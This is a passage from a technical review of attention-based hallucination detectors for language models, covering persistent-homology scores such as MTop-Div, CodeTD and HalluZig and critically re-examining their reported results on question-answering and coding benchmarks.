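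## What persistent-homology features compute

Barcodes keep some of the information that LapEigvals discards, because they depend on which tokens are strongly linked. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues first computed them from attention maps in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2021), to tell machine-written text from human writing. They ran each text through BERT, an older language model whose tokens attend to later words as well as earlier ones. They described each head's graph by its numbers of components and loops at fixed cut-offs, by the lengths of its bars, and by its distance from standard patterns, such as every token attending to the one before it.

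The most useful single number was the total length of the bars for components, which tended to be lower for human writing. Attention in human texts was more concentrated on the edges of the spanning tree, while in machine-written texts it was spread more evenly over all the edges. Kushnareva and colleagues also found that the features retain information about sentence length and the depth of the grammatical structure, but little about meaning. This makes sense because a barcode records how strongly tokens are linked, not which words they are. Voronkova and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Cherniavskii and colleagues used the topology of attention maps to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable.

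Neither task involves a prompt and a response. To look for ungrounded answers, one needs a barcode that compares two groups of tokens.

### From point clouds to tokens

Barannikov and colleagues published such a comparison, Manifold Topology Divergence, in 2021. It was designed for two clouds of points, such as real data and a model's outputs. The method sets all distances within one cloud to zero, so that this cloud counts as a single piece from the start, and then builds a barcode for the two clouds together. Any remaining bars come from the way the other cloud differs from the first. *Topology-Aware CLIP Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes the total length of the bars for loops as a common way to turn this barcode into a score. The attention literature has mostly used the bars for components instead.

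Tokens in an attention graph have no coordinates, only distances between pairs. These distances are not a true metric, since an indirect route can be shorter than the direct one. Bazarova and colleagues acknowledge that they are working in a "non-metric space". The barcode is still well defined, since building it only requires sorting the edges by length, but arguments that rely on geometry need further justification.

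Voronkova and colleagues argue that 1 minus attention should behave something like an angular distance, because the dot product of two token vectors measures the angle between them if all the vectors have roughly the same length. This argument has two problems. An attention head takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, and these come from different learned matrices, so a token need not even be close to itself. The softmax also makes each weight depend on the rest of its row, so the same dot product gives a smaller weight in a longer text, where attention is divided among more tokens.

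### MTop-Div and the spanning forest

Bazarova and colleagues adapt the method to attention by setting the distance between every pair of prompt tokens to zero, because they expect links within the prompt to contribute mostly noise. MTop-Div is the total length of the finite bars for connected components in the resulting graph.

In the small map, tokens 1 and 2 form the prompt, so they merge at threshold zero. Token 4 joins them at 0.3 through its edge to token 1, and token 3 joins at 0.5, also through token 1. The bars have lengths 0.3 and 0.5, so MTop-Div is 0.8, or 0.4 per response token.

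Bazarova and colleagues prove that MTop-Div equals the length of the minimum spanning forest that attaches the response to the prompt. A forest is a set of edges without cycles, and this one must give every response token a path to some prompt token. The proof uses Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method for finding a minimum spanning tree. The algorithm goes through the edges from shortest to longest and keeps an edge only if it joins two separate pieces, which is also when a bar ends. Edges within the prompt have length zero, so only the edges that attach the response add to the total.

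The forest has one edge for each response token, and no edge is longer than 1. MTop-Div therefore lies between 0 and the number of response tokens, and dividing it by that number gives a score between 0 and 1.

Voronkova and colleagues equivalently describe this quantity as the area under a curve that plots, for each threshold, the number of pieces of the response that have not yet joined the prompt. The small map has two such pieces up to 0.3 and one from 0.3 to 0.5, so the area is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

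A model chooses each new token using the attention row of the token before it, but MTop-Div uses the response tokens' own rows, which the model computes after choosing them. Setting the prompt distances to zero discards the last prompt token's row, which the model uses to choose the first response token. If the answer is a single token, MTop-Div is 1 minus that token's largest attention weight on any prompt token, and it includes none of the attention from the step in which the model chose the answer.

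### How much of the score is topology

MTop-Div is at most the sum, over response tokens, of 1 minus the largest attention weight the token gives to any earlier token. This is the length of the graph that links each response token to the earlier token it attends to most. Every link goes to an earlier token, so following the links back from any response token eventually leads to the prompt. The links therefore form a spanning forest, and the minimum spanning forest, whose length is MTop-Div, can't be longer.

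For the small map, the bound is (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.7) = 0.8, which equals the exact score. The topology adds nothing here, because the score can be computed from the largest off-diagonal weight in each response row.

The forest can be shorter than the bound if a token has a stronger link to a later token than to any earlier one. Suppose the two response tokens have these rows instead:

| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 |
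|---|---|---|---|---|
| from token 3 (response) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| from token 4 (response) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Token 3 attends mostly to itself and gives no earlier token an attention weight above 0.1. The bound is 0.9 + 0.55 = 1.45. But token 4 attends fairly strongly to both token 1 and token 3, so the minimum forest attaches token 4 to token 1 and token 3 to token 4, for a length of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1.

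Such a shortcut requires a later token to have two strong links. The weights in that token's row sum to 1, so the weaker link can't exceed 0.5, and the shortcut reduces length only if it replaces an even weaker link. MTop-Div therefore equals the bound exactly if every response token gives at least half its attention to one earlier token, which will often be the case in heads with a strong attention sink.

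MTop-Div also has a lower bound. Each response token has its own edge leading towards the prompt, and that edge can't be shorter than the shortest edge touching the token. MTop-Div is therefore at least the sum, over response tokens, of 1 minus the largest weight between that token and any other token, earlier or later. In the example with the shortcut, this lower bound is 1.1, again the exact score. MTop-Div thus lies between two sums of largest weights, and only the variation left between them could be called topological. Bazarova and colleagues compare their score with several other attention features, including entropy and attention to the first token, but not with the largest weight in each row, so it is unclear whether the spanning forest contributes anything to detection.

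The bound also shows that MTop-Div measures how concentrated each response token's attention is, much more than whether that attention goes to the prompt. The boundary between prompt and response determines which rows enter the sum, but a strong link to an earlier response token counts as much as a strong link to a prompt token. The table below gives the scores for four hypothetical responses of 100 tokens. In the third, no prompt token gets more than 0.1 of the first response token's attention.

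| Where each response token's attention goes | Share on the prompt | MTop-Div per response token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to the source word it is copying | at least 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to the opening marker | at least 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to the preceding response token | at most 0.1 after the first token | 0.11 |
| evenly over 100 words of the source | almost all | 0.99 |

A response that copies its source gets the same MTop-Div score as one that attends only to the sink, and nearly the same score as one that attends almost entirely to itself. A response that draws evenly on the whole source gets by far the worst score. The lookback ratio would group these cases differently, and only the response that attends almost entirely to itself would look ungrounded. MTop-Div is more plausible as a sign of grounding in a copying head, where a single strong link usually means that the head is copying something.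 How to interpret the score therefore depends heavily on which heads the detector uses.

Bazarova and colleagues also prove that MTop-Div is stable, meaning that if no attention weight changes by more than ε, the score per response token changes by at most ε. This is useful, but the upper bound has the same property, because the largest weight in a row can't change by more than ε either. LapEigvals is stable too. Each of its eigenvalues is an average of attention weights minus a single weight, so it changes by at most 2ε, and sorting the eigenvalues can't increase the largest change between the old list and the new one. Voronkova and colleagues argue that spectral detectors lack such stability because eigenvalues that lie close together can swap places, and they suggest this as a reason why their own detector transfers better than LapEigvals, but the 2ε bound holds even when eigenvalues swap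 places.

### MTop-Div as a measure of novelty

Bazarova and colleagues also interpret MTop-Div as a measure of how much new information the response adds to the prompt. Their argument starts from a way of estimating entropy, which here means how widely points are spread out. For n points in a space of d dimensions, with a minimum spanning tree of length L, the estimate is

H = d log L − (d − 1) log n + a constant.

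A longer tree means higher entropy. The paper shows that MTop-Div is at least as large as the increase in tree length from adding the response tokens to the prompt tokens, and concludes that a higher MTop-Div indicates a more novel response.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion. It guarantees that a large increase in tree length comes with a high score, but the conclusion requires that a high score come with a large increase. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with a weak link of 0.1, so its tree has length 0.9, and a single response token gives 0.45 attention to each of them. The new tree runs through the response token and has length 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1, an increase of only 0.2, while MTop-Div is 0.55. The score is larger than the increase because the response token also brings the two prompt tokens closer together.

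A more basic problem with the entropy formula is that it assumes points in a metric space with a definite number of dimensions. In a bounded region of such a space, points crowd together as their number grows, so the tree's edges get shorter. In two dimensions, for example, the tree's length grows at most in proportion to the square root of n. But with attention distances, if no token's attention to another exceeds 0.7, every edge has a length of at least 0.3, regardless of the size of the text, so the tree's length grows at least in proportion to n. No finite number of dimensions fits that growth, so there is no sensible value of d to put into the formula.

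The interpretation also conflicts with the ordinary meaning of novelty. As the table shows, a response can get a low score by attending to the opening marker, regardless of what the response says. Bazarova and colleagues describe a score of zero as the ideal case, in which every response token attaches to the prompt through links of weight 1 and the model "knows what to look at". But a head that gave all its attention to the opening marker would also score zero.

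### Loops

CodeTD, Voronkova and colleagues' detector for program code, uses loops as well as components. Triangles count as filled in, and every prompt token is connected to every other from the start, so loops within the prompt leave no bars. The loops that do leave bars are detours from one prompt token through one or more response tokens to another prompt token.

The small map has no such loop, but this one does:

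| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from token 3 (response) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| from token 4 (response) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Token 3 joins token 1 at 0.4. At 0.6, token 4 joins both token 2 and token 3, which completes a square through all four tokens. The square's two diagonals, between tokens 2 and 3 and between tokens 1 and 4, appear at 0.9 and divide it into filled triangles. The loop therefore has a bar from 0.6 to 0.9, with length 0.3.

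These are loops only if one ignores the direction of attention. Kushnareva and colleagues could count directed cycles in BERT, where two tokens can attend to each other. In a model with a causal mask, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the only possible directed cycles are tokens' links to themselves. Information therefore doesn't circulate around the loops in CodeTD.

An attention sink also tends to remove loops. If two tokens both have stronger links to the sink than to each other, the edge between them completes a triangle with the sink, and the triangle is filled in immediately. If this holds for every pair of tokens, the barcode has no bars for loops. In one of the heads that Voronkova and colleagues illustrate, the barcode for loops is empty for every example, although they don't say whether a sink is responsible.

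CodeTD computes six numbers for each head:

- the total length of the component bars, with distances in the prompt set to zero, divided by the number of response tokens (this is MTop-Div per response token)
- the same total with distances in the response set to zero instead, divided by the number of prompt tokens
- the two corresponding totals for loops
- the average self-attention weight in the prompt, and the average in the response

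A model with 1,024 heads yields 6,144 numbers, which go into XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. Voronkova and colleagues include the self-attention weights, which lie on the diagonal of the attention matrix, because no edge of the graph represents them directly. CodeTD is therefore partly the same kind of detector as AttentionScore, which also depends on the diagonal.

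Reversing the roles of prompt and response gives a different quantity, for which every prompt token must be attached to the response. One way to do this is to link each prompt token after the first to the earlier token it attends to most, then add the strongest link between any response token and any prompt token. In the small map this gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which is also the exact value. Only the last link involves the response. The others depend on the prompt alone, because prompt tokens can't attend to later ones. A classifier could therefore use this feature to recognise difficult programming problems without learning anything about the quality of the solution.

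It is also unclear whether long bars should indicate a correct program or a faulty one. A high total for components means, by definition, that the links between prompt and response are weak. Voronkova and colleagues say this in several places, but in one passage they describe a low score as the sign that a program is detached from its specification. For loops, they propose that correct programs attach tightly to the prompt, so loops are filled in quickly and leave short bars. Yet in a head they use as an illustration, with the roles of prompt and response reversed, correct programs tend to have more and longer bars for loops. This could happen as in the example above, where token 3 depends on one part of the prompt and token 4 depends on both another part and token 3, as might be expected when a line of code combines two requirements. The detector doesn't need an answer to this question,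 because XGBoost learns from the labels which values go with errors, but a good result wouldn't confirm the proposed explanation.

### Zigzag persistence across layers

MTop-Div and the CodeTD features describe one head at a time. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) examines how attention changes from layer to layer. An ordinary filtration only adds edges, so it can't represent a strong link in one layer that is absent from the next. Zigzag persistence extends the method to allow edges to disappear as well.

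Samaga and colleagues average all the heads of a layer into one map and keep the strongest 10% of its weights as the edges of a graph. Between the graphs of consecutive layers, they insert their union, a graph with every edge that appears in either. Moving from a layer to the union only adds edges, and moving from the union to the next layer only removes them. The bars show which layers a loop lasts through, whereas in the other methods they show a range of attention thresholds.

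Here is an example with four tokens and three layers, each with four edges.

| Stage | Edges | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 1–4 | 1-2-3 |
| Union of layers 1 and 2 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 1–4, 3–4 | 1-2-3 and 1-3-4 |
| Layer 2 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 | 1-2-3 |
| Union of layers 2 and 3 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 1–4, 3–4 | 1-2-3 and 1-3-4 |
| Layer 3 | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 3–4 | 1-3-4 |

The loop through tokens 1, 2 and 3 lasts from layer 1 to the second union and ends when the edge between tokens 2 and 3 disappears in layer 3. The loop through tokens 1, 3 and 4 first appears in a union, although neither adjacent layer contains it. Samaga and colleagues discard bars that span fewer than five layers as noise, which removes such artefacts.

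HalluZig counts triangles as loops, whereas CodeTD fills them in. This makes HalluZig's barcode much simpler than the mathematics behind it suggests. With nothing filled in, a loop carries over from one layer to the next only if both layers contain all its edges. The number of bars that span a given run of layers is therefore the number of independent loops in the graph of edges that all those layers share. This equals the graph's edge count minus its node count plus its number of components. HalluZig thus mainly measures how many of the strongest links persist across successive layers.

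If every layer in the run keeps the link from each token to the opening marker, each link between two other tokens closes exactly one triangle through the marker, so there is one loop for every such link. A loop that lasts for ten layers is then a pair of tokens with a strong link in ten successive layers, which makes it hard to interpret these loops as paths of reasoning.

By the same formula, the number of loops depends strongly on the length of the text. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 token pairs. Keeping 10% of them gives 495 edges and at least 396 independent loops in each layer, regardless of the text's content. For 1,000 tokens, the minimum is 48,951 loops.

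A classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, so Samaga and colleagues try three ways of summarising the barcode:

- A persistence image plots each bar as a point, with the layer where it starts on one axis and the layer where it ends on the other. It then blurs the points and reads off the brightness on a grid of 32 by 32 cells.
- Persistence entropy divides each bar's length by the total length of all the bars and computes the Shannon entropy of these shares. Bars of lengths 2, 1 and 1, for example, have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and an entropy of 1.04.
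- A Betti curve records how many bars are present at each of 32 points along the sequence of layers.

All three tend to increase with the number of bars. If all bars had the same length, the entropy would be the logarithm of their number, about 6.0 for 400 bars and 10.6 for 40,000. Discarding short bars weakens the connection with text length, but Samaga and colleagues describe no correction for length. If hallucinated answers in a dataset tend to be longer or shorter than sound ones, the random forest classifier could use that difference.

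HalluZig also has no input that marks where the prompt ends, and averaging the heads dilutes the contribution of any single copying head. Samaga and colleagues mention this dilution as a limitation and say they average partly to keep the computation manageable.

### Computing costs

Bars for components take little time to compute. Kushnareva and colleagues note that the time grows in proportion to the number of edges, so it grows no faster with text length than the time it takes to run the model. Bars for loops take longer, and Kushnareva and colleagues found that leaving them out made their detector much faster with only a small loss of accuracy.

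A calculation that is fast for one head can take a long time for a thousand. Bazarova and colleagues think computing MTop-Div for every head takes too much computation, which is one reason their detector, TOHA, uses at most ten. On 16 test questions, TOHA was about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares an answer with other answers to the same question, even when SelfCheckGPT generated only one extra answer. CodeTD uses all heads and also computes features of loops. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average time per programming problem from 6.2 to 11.5 seconds. Voronkova and colleagues compute the features while the model is running because storing all the attention maps for about 4,100 short programs would require between 578 and 996 gigabytes, depending on the model.

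Samaga and colleagues call the computation HalluZig requires its main limitation, especially for long texts. The worst-case running time of their algorithm grows with the number of nodes and edges raised to the power of about 2.37. Because the number of edges grows with the square of the text length, doubling the text could multiply the running time by about 27. They point out that a much faster algorithm exists for graphs. For bars that span several layers, one could also count the shared edges and components directly, since a model with 32 layers has only 528 runs of consecutive layers to check.

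## Experiments on wrong answers to questions and coding tasks

Many tests of attention features use questions or programming problems without a source text, so the labels record only whether an answer is right. To test LapEigvals this way, Binkowski and colleagues had three open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5) answer about 38,000 questions from six public sets. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, NQ-Open of questions that people typed into Google, and TruthfulQA of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The others are SQuADv2 and CoQA, whose questions originally came with passages, and the question-answering part of HaluEval. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference answers and marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal. The team discarded the refusals, trained a logistic regression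 on 80% of the remaining answers and tested it on the rest.

The models probably did not see the SQuADv2 passages, because the published prompt has five worked examples and a slot for the question but no slot for a passage. This is less certain for CoQA, whose questions come from conversations about a story and often make little sense without it. Binkowski and colleagues also chose CoQA to test longer inputs, so they may have put the story in the question slot. Either way, the judge was told only to check whether the answer matches a reference, so the labels measure correctness in all six sets.

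### Trained probes on quiz questions

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word.

| Question set | AttentionScore (untrained) | Probe on log-determinants | Probe on largest self-attention weights | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| HaluEval | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
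| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.829 |
| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.791 |

The largest gain is between the first two columns, which both use the log-determinants of the heads. AttentionScore adds them up without using labels, while the probe keeps each head separate and learns from labels which heads matter and in which direction. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC is 0.31 higher. Replacing the log-determinants with Laplacian eigenvalues, as LapEigvals does, adds another 0.047. LapEigvals was also the best of the four methods on most datasets with the other two models, although its scores for Llama-3.2-3B were lower, down to 0.693 on NQ-Open.

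Part of LapEigvals' lead over the self-attention weights may come from the prompt. The prompt opens with the same five worked examples for every question, and tokens can attend only backwards, so the self-attention weights of the example tokens never change. They take up places in the list of largest weights but carry no information. The Laplacian eigenvalues of the same tokens do change, because they include the attention the examples receive from the question and answer. Binkowski and colleagues tried four prompts on TriviaQA with this model. LapEigvals led the self-attention weights by 0.046 with five examples and by 0.042 with one, but by only 0.020 with each of the two prompts without examples. Four single runs are thin evidence, but they suggest that the Laplacian's advantage would be smaller in ordinary use.

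Using all layers together consistently helped. At temperature 0.1, the LapEigvals probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.05 and 0.09 higher with all 32 layers than with the best single layer. The best layer varied with the question set, from the 15th to the last, so anyone using a single layer would have to find the best one for each set.

The effect of temperature is less clear. In one experiment, Binkowski and colleagues drew equal numbers of right and wrong TriviaQA answers at each temperature, and every probe did better at higher temperatures. In the full results for Llama-3.1-8B, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the AUROC of LapEigvals by 0.007 to 0.034 on five datasets and lowered it slightly on CoQA. For Llama-3.2-3B on NQ-Open, the AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.693. At a higher temperature, a model will sometimes pick an unlikely word and miss a question it would normally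 get right, which changes the mix of errors. These errors may be easier to detect than false beliefs, but nobody has separated the two in these data.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Each comes from a single training run. Binkowski and colleagues also tried five values of k, the number of eigenvalues per head, and reported the one that scored best, apparently on the test answers. Overfitting is a particular risk on TruthfulQA, where the probe has up to 512 inputs and only about 600 training answers. At temperature 0.1, the probe on self-attention weights scored 0.979 on the training answers and 0.819 on the test answers. LapEigvals had a smaller gap, scoring 0.903 and 0.822.

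The statistical argument for the Laplacian is also weaker than it looks. Binkowski and colleagues compared right and wrong TriviaQA answers head by head and found a significant difference in 91% of heads for the Laplacian eigenvalues and in 80% for the log-determinants. But for each head, they counted an answer's ten largest eigenvalues as ten separate data points, while each answer had one log-determinant. Counting ten related values per answer makes it easier to reach significance, even if none of them is more informative than the log-determinant.

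### Curvature features

Jalilifard and colleagues copied most of this set-up to test their curvature-based features. They used TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, two temperatures and four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B), which gives 16 combinations. Qwen3-32B is larger than the others and writes out its reasoning before it answers. They compared their detector with LapEigvals and with EigenScore, which generates several answers to the same question and measures how much the model's internal states vary between them. They ran EigenScore without the reworded prompts of its original design, which may have weakened it. Their reason was that ordinary users send only one prompt.

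The reported average gain is about 3.4 points, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC. That figure is consistent with taking the best version of the detector and averaging its gains over both rivals. The basic version beats LapEigvals by 2.9 points, with a mean AUROC of 0.804 compared with 0.775. It loses to LapEigvals in one of the 16 combinations and to EigenScore in two.

Most of this performance comes from self-attention. The basic version uses three percentiles of outgoingness, which depend only on the diagonal of the attention map, and one entropy. The lowest percentile alone averages 0.781, slightly above LapEigvals, and all three together reach 0.793. The entropy adds another 1.1 points. This seems to conflict with the results of Binkowski and colleagues, whose probe on self-attention weights usually lost to LapEigvals. The percentiles may do better because three numbers per head leave less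 room for overfitting than a hundred do. It may also help that they describe the whole range of weights, including those of the answer, and not just the largest ones.

Jalilifard and colleagues describe a significant drop in performance on Qwen3-32B and suggest that the model's explicit reasoning makes the features less informative. The detector's AUROC on Qwen fell to 0.735 on TruthfulQA at temperature 1.0, the lowest in the study, but its average on Qwen was 0.784, barely below the 0.788 on Mistral. The averages on Llama and Phi-4 were 0.815 and 0.831. Label errors could also explain the lower averages on Qwen and Mistral. GPT-4 judged the answers, and when the team checked 100 of its verdicts by hand for each model, it was right for 92% of Llama's answers, 91% of Phi-4's, 88% of Mistral's and 87% of Qwen's. Random errors in the test labels pull any detector's AUROC towards 0.5, so the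 detector may be no worse on Qwen and Mistral than on the other two models. With only 100 checks per model, though, the differences in label accuracy could be due to chance.

The hand checks also showed that the judge sometimes passed an answer that began correctly and then added an invented detail, whereas Jalilifard and colleagues counted a whole response as hallucinated if any small part of it was false. The labels for longer answers therefore depend partly on how much of the answer the judge takes into account.

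### HalluZig and the choice of seed

Samaga and colleagues tested HalluZig on FAVA, a collection of encyclopedia-style passages in which human annotators marked errors. The labels apply to finished passages, so the three models in the experiment only read the text and supplied attention maps. The main results table gives the best of several training runs with different random seeds, while the appendix gives the mean of five runs, which is a fairer estimate. The scores below are for persistence images, the most successful of the three ways of summarising the barcode.

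| Model reading the passage | AttentionScore | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.723 | 0.821 | 0.787 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.682 | 0.826 | 0.789 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.717 | 0.833 | 0.792 |

Even when the means are compared, HalluZig leads AttentionScore by 0.06 to 0.11. But HalluZig is a trained classifier, while AttentionScore involves no training. In the experiments of Binkowski and colleagues, training a probe on the same log-determinants that AttentionScore uses raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3, so a lead of this size doesn't show that the topology contributes anything. The other two summaries, persistence entropy and the Betti curve, averaged between 0.70 and 0.73, about the same as AttentionScore. Samaga and colleagues also took the AttentionScore figures from the original paper on that method, so the two detectors were not tested on the same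 selection of passages.

The test set was small. Most of the published percentages are consistent with a set of 92 passages, 56 of them hallucinated. The results also depend on settings that seem minor. When Samaga and colleagues kept only loops lasting at least seven layers, the AUROC for persistence entropy was 0.778 with the strongest 30% of attention weights as edges and 0.574 with the strongest 10%. The AUROC for persistence images varied much less, from about 0.71 to 0.74 across all the tuning runs.

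Samaga and colleagues conclude from two further experiments that the signal lies in how attention changes between layers, and that it forms before the last ones. In the first, a version that analysed each layer separately scored 12.78 points lower than the zigzag version on F1, a measure that combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that are right. In the second, HalluZig reached 98% of its final F1 using only the first 70% of the layers.

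F1 is a poor measure for either purpose here. A detector that labelled all 92 passages hallucinated would catch the 56 that are, for an F1 of about 0.757. HalluZig's best F1 scores on FAVA are between 0.80 and 0.82, so this detector would reach 92 to 94% of the final score for the two models in the depth experiment. Reaching 98% at 70% of the depth is therefore only weak evidence about where the signal forms. If the first experiment also used these passages, the version without zigzags had an F1 below 0.757, worse than labelling everything hallucinated. Outperforming that version would then be little evidence that changes between layers are important. AUROCs for both experiments would be more informative, because a detector that gives every passage the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

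HalluZig did less well on questions. Its mean AUROC was 0.683 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.673 for Llama-3.2-3B on NQ-Open, and 0.659 and 0.621 on TruthfulQA. For LapEigvals, Samaga and colleagues report 0.748 and 0.693 on NQ-Open, and 0.589 and 0.539 on TruthfulQA. So when HalluZig is judged by its mean rather than its best run, LapEigvals scores higher on NQ-Open and HalluZig scores higher on TruthfulQA. Samaga and colleagues say that all the scores for rival methods come from their own reruns. However, six of the twelve match the figures of Binkowski and colleagues to three decimals, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because the answers were generated at a different temperature and labelled with a different prompt. The LapEigvals scores on TruthfulQA are not among the six.

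### LapEigvals on TruthfulQA in three papers

Three teams have now reported an AUROC for LapEigvals on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, and the results range from 0.589 to 0.829.

| Reported by | Judge | Wrong and correct answers | Temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binkowski and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, any reference answer | about 500 and 250 | 0.1 | 0.822 |
| Binkowski and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, any reference answer | about 500 and 250 | 1.0 | 0.829 |
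| Jalilifard and colleagues | GPT-4 | no separate count | 0.1 | 0.805 |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | GPT-4 | no separate count | 1.0 | 0.783 |
| Samaga and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, single best answer | 711 and 91 | 0.7 | 0.589 |

The first four scores are consistent with each other, because a fifth of TruthfulQA is about 150 answers, and the sampling error on a test set of that size is about 0.06 in either direction by a standard approximation. Only the score of 0.589 needs an explanation.

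Samaga and colleagues attribute it to temperature and to the imbalance between wrong and correct answers. Temperature can hardly be the reason, because their temperature lies between the two values that the other teams used, and switching between those values changed the AUROC by only about 0.01 or 0.02.

The imbalance is a better explanation, because a probe needs both correct and wrong answers to learn from. Of the 91 correct answers, about 73 are in the training set and about 18 are in the test set. With so few, overfitting becomes more likely, and the sampling error roughly doubles to 0.13. That error is large, but not enough to account for the whole gap by itself.

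The imbalance probably comes from the labels. Binkowski and colleagues had their judge accept an answer if it matched any reference answer. Samaga and colleagues gave their judge only the best answer and told it to report a hallucination if the model's answer "introduces facts not in the best answer". Under that rule, a correct answer with an extra true detail counts as hallucinated, and so may a correct answer that makes a different point from the reference. This would explain why Samaga and colleagues found so many more wrong answers than Binkowski and colleagues did for a similar model and the same questions. The rule also changes what the probe has to predict, because a long answer is more likely to contain something extra, true or not.

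Labelling one set of answers with both prompts would settle the matter, but nobody has done this. The spread of 0.24 for one method on one set of questions is about eight times the average gain that Jalilifard and colleagues report over LapEigvals. Comparing a new detector's score with one from another paper is therefore close to meaningless unless both scores were computed on the same answers and labels.

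### Programs that fail their tests

For code, test results replace a judge's verdicts. Voronkova and colleagues evaluated CodeTD on ten code models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. The main experiments use five models of about 7 billion parameters and three Python benchmarks: HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short exercises, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks are closer to practical programming. A fourth benchmark, MultiPL-E, translates HumanEval into other languages. The models wrote 25 programs for each HumanEval problem, 5 for each MBPP problem and 1 for each BigCodeBench task, at temperature 0.8. The team divided the problems into five groups, trained CodeTD on four and tested it on the fifth, so that no problem appeared in both training and testing.

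Averaged over the five models, CodeTD had an AUROC of 0.831 on HumanEval and 0.815 on MBPP, compared with 0.801 and 0.786 for LapEigvals. The table gives the results on BigCodeBench. The third column uses the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, a simple measure of its confidence, and the last column uses only the number of tokens in the program.

| Model | CodeTD | LapEigvals | Log-probability | Program length |
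|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.692 | 0.646 | 0.501 | 0.547 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.794 | 0.617 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.571 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.700 | 0.664 | 0.515 | 0.557 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.547 | 0.539 |

The length baseline is valuable because many attention features depend on text length and none of the three question-answering studies includes one. Here length alone does little better than guessing, so it can't explain CodeTD's results. Only 5.9% of StarCoder2's programs passed, and even log-probability did well at finding them, which suggests that many of its failures were unusually obvious.

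CodeTD's lead over LapEigvals is small but fairly consistent. On BigCodeBench it averages two points, and a combined significance test gives p = 0.017, which is probably too low because the test treats the five rounds of training as independent although they share most of their data. In the other programming languages, CodeTD equalled or beat every attention-based method it was compared with in 16 of 19 combinations of model and language. The largest exception was CodeLlama on Java, where CodeTD scored 0.768 and a classifier on log-determinants scored 0.852.

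The comparison also put LapEigvals at some disadvantage. Voronkova and colleagues limited it to six eigenvalues per head to match the number of CodeTD features, whereas Binkowski and colleagues usually got their best results with 100. On TriviaQA, the number of eigenvalues had little effect on LapEigvals' performance, but nobody has checked whether this holds for code.

Voronkova and colleagues traced the source of CodeTD's advantage with a feature ablation. They first trained the classifier on only two numbers per head, the average self-attention weights of the prompt and of the program, and then added the topological features. The table averages results over the four models for which they report both this ablation and LapEigvals.

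| Input | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals | 0.794 | 0.783 |
| Average self-attention only | 0.818 | 0.795 |
| All CodeTD features | 0.825 | 0.811 |

On HumanEval, the two averages account for more than three quarters of the lead over LapEigvals, and the topology adds less than one point. On MBPP, the averages account for just under half of the lead. Topology adds more with two smaller Qwen models, up to 5.8 points on HumanEval for the 3-billion-parameter version, but it slightly lowers the HumanEval scores for StarCoder2 and Magicoder. As with the curvature features, most of the performance comes from a few summaries of the diagonal of the attention map.

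Stronger models can also judge code by reading it. Voronkova and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, whether each MBPP program by DeepSeek-Coder was correct. Its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.812 for CodeTD, and its written reasoning went through the programs line by line. A classifier given both R1's verdicts and CodeTD's attention features reached 0.932, so the attention maps contain some information that the verdicts don't. R1 is the better choice for accuracy alone, but CodeTD takes less compute.

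### Hard problems and faulty programs

Programs for hard problems usually fail, so a detector can get a good AUROC on code by recognising hard problems from their descriptions, even if it can't tell a good solution from a bad one for the same problem. Some of CodeTD's best features can only recognise hard problems. For CodeLlama on HumanEval, the average self-attention weight of the prompt in one head alone has an AUROC of 0.746. The model computes these weights before it writes any code, so they are identical for all 25 programs that answer the same problem, and the AUROC comes entirely from differences between problems. By comparison, log-probability reaches 0.641 for this model and the full detector reaches 0.856. Voronkova and colleagues chose this head as one of the best of about a thousand, which inflates the figure, but the same feature also reaches 0.631 on MBPP.

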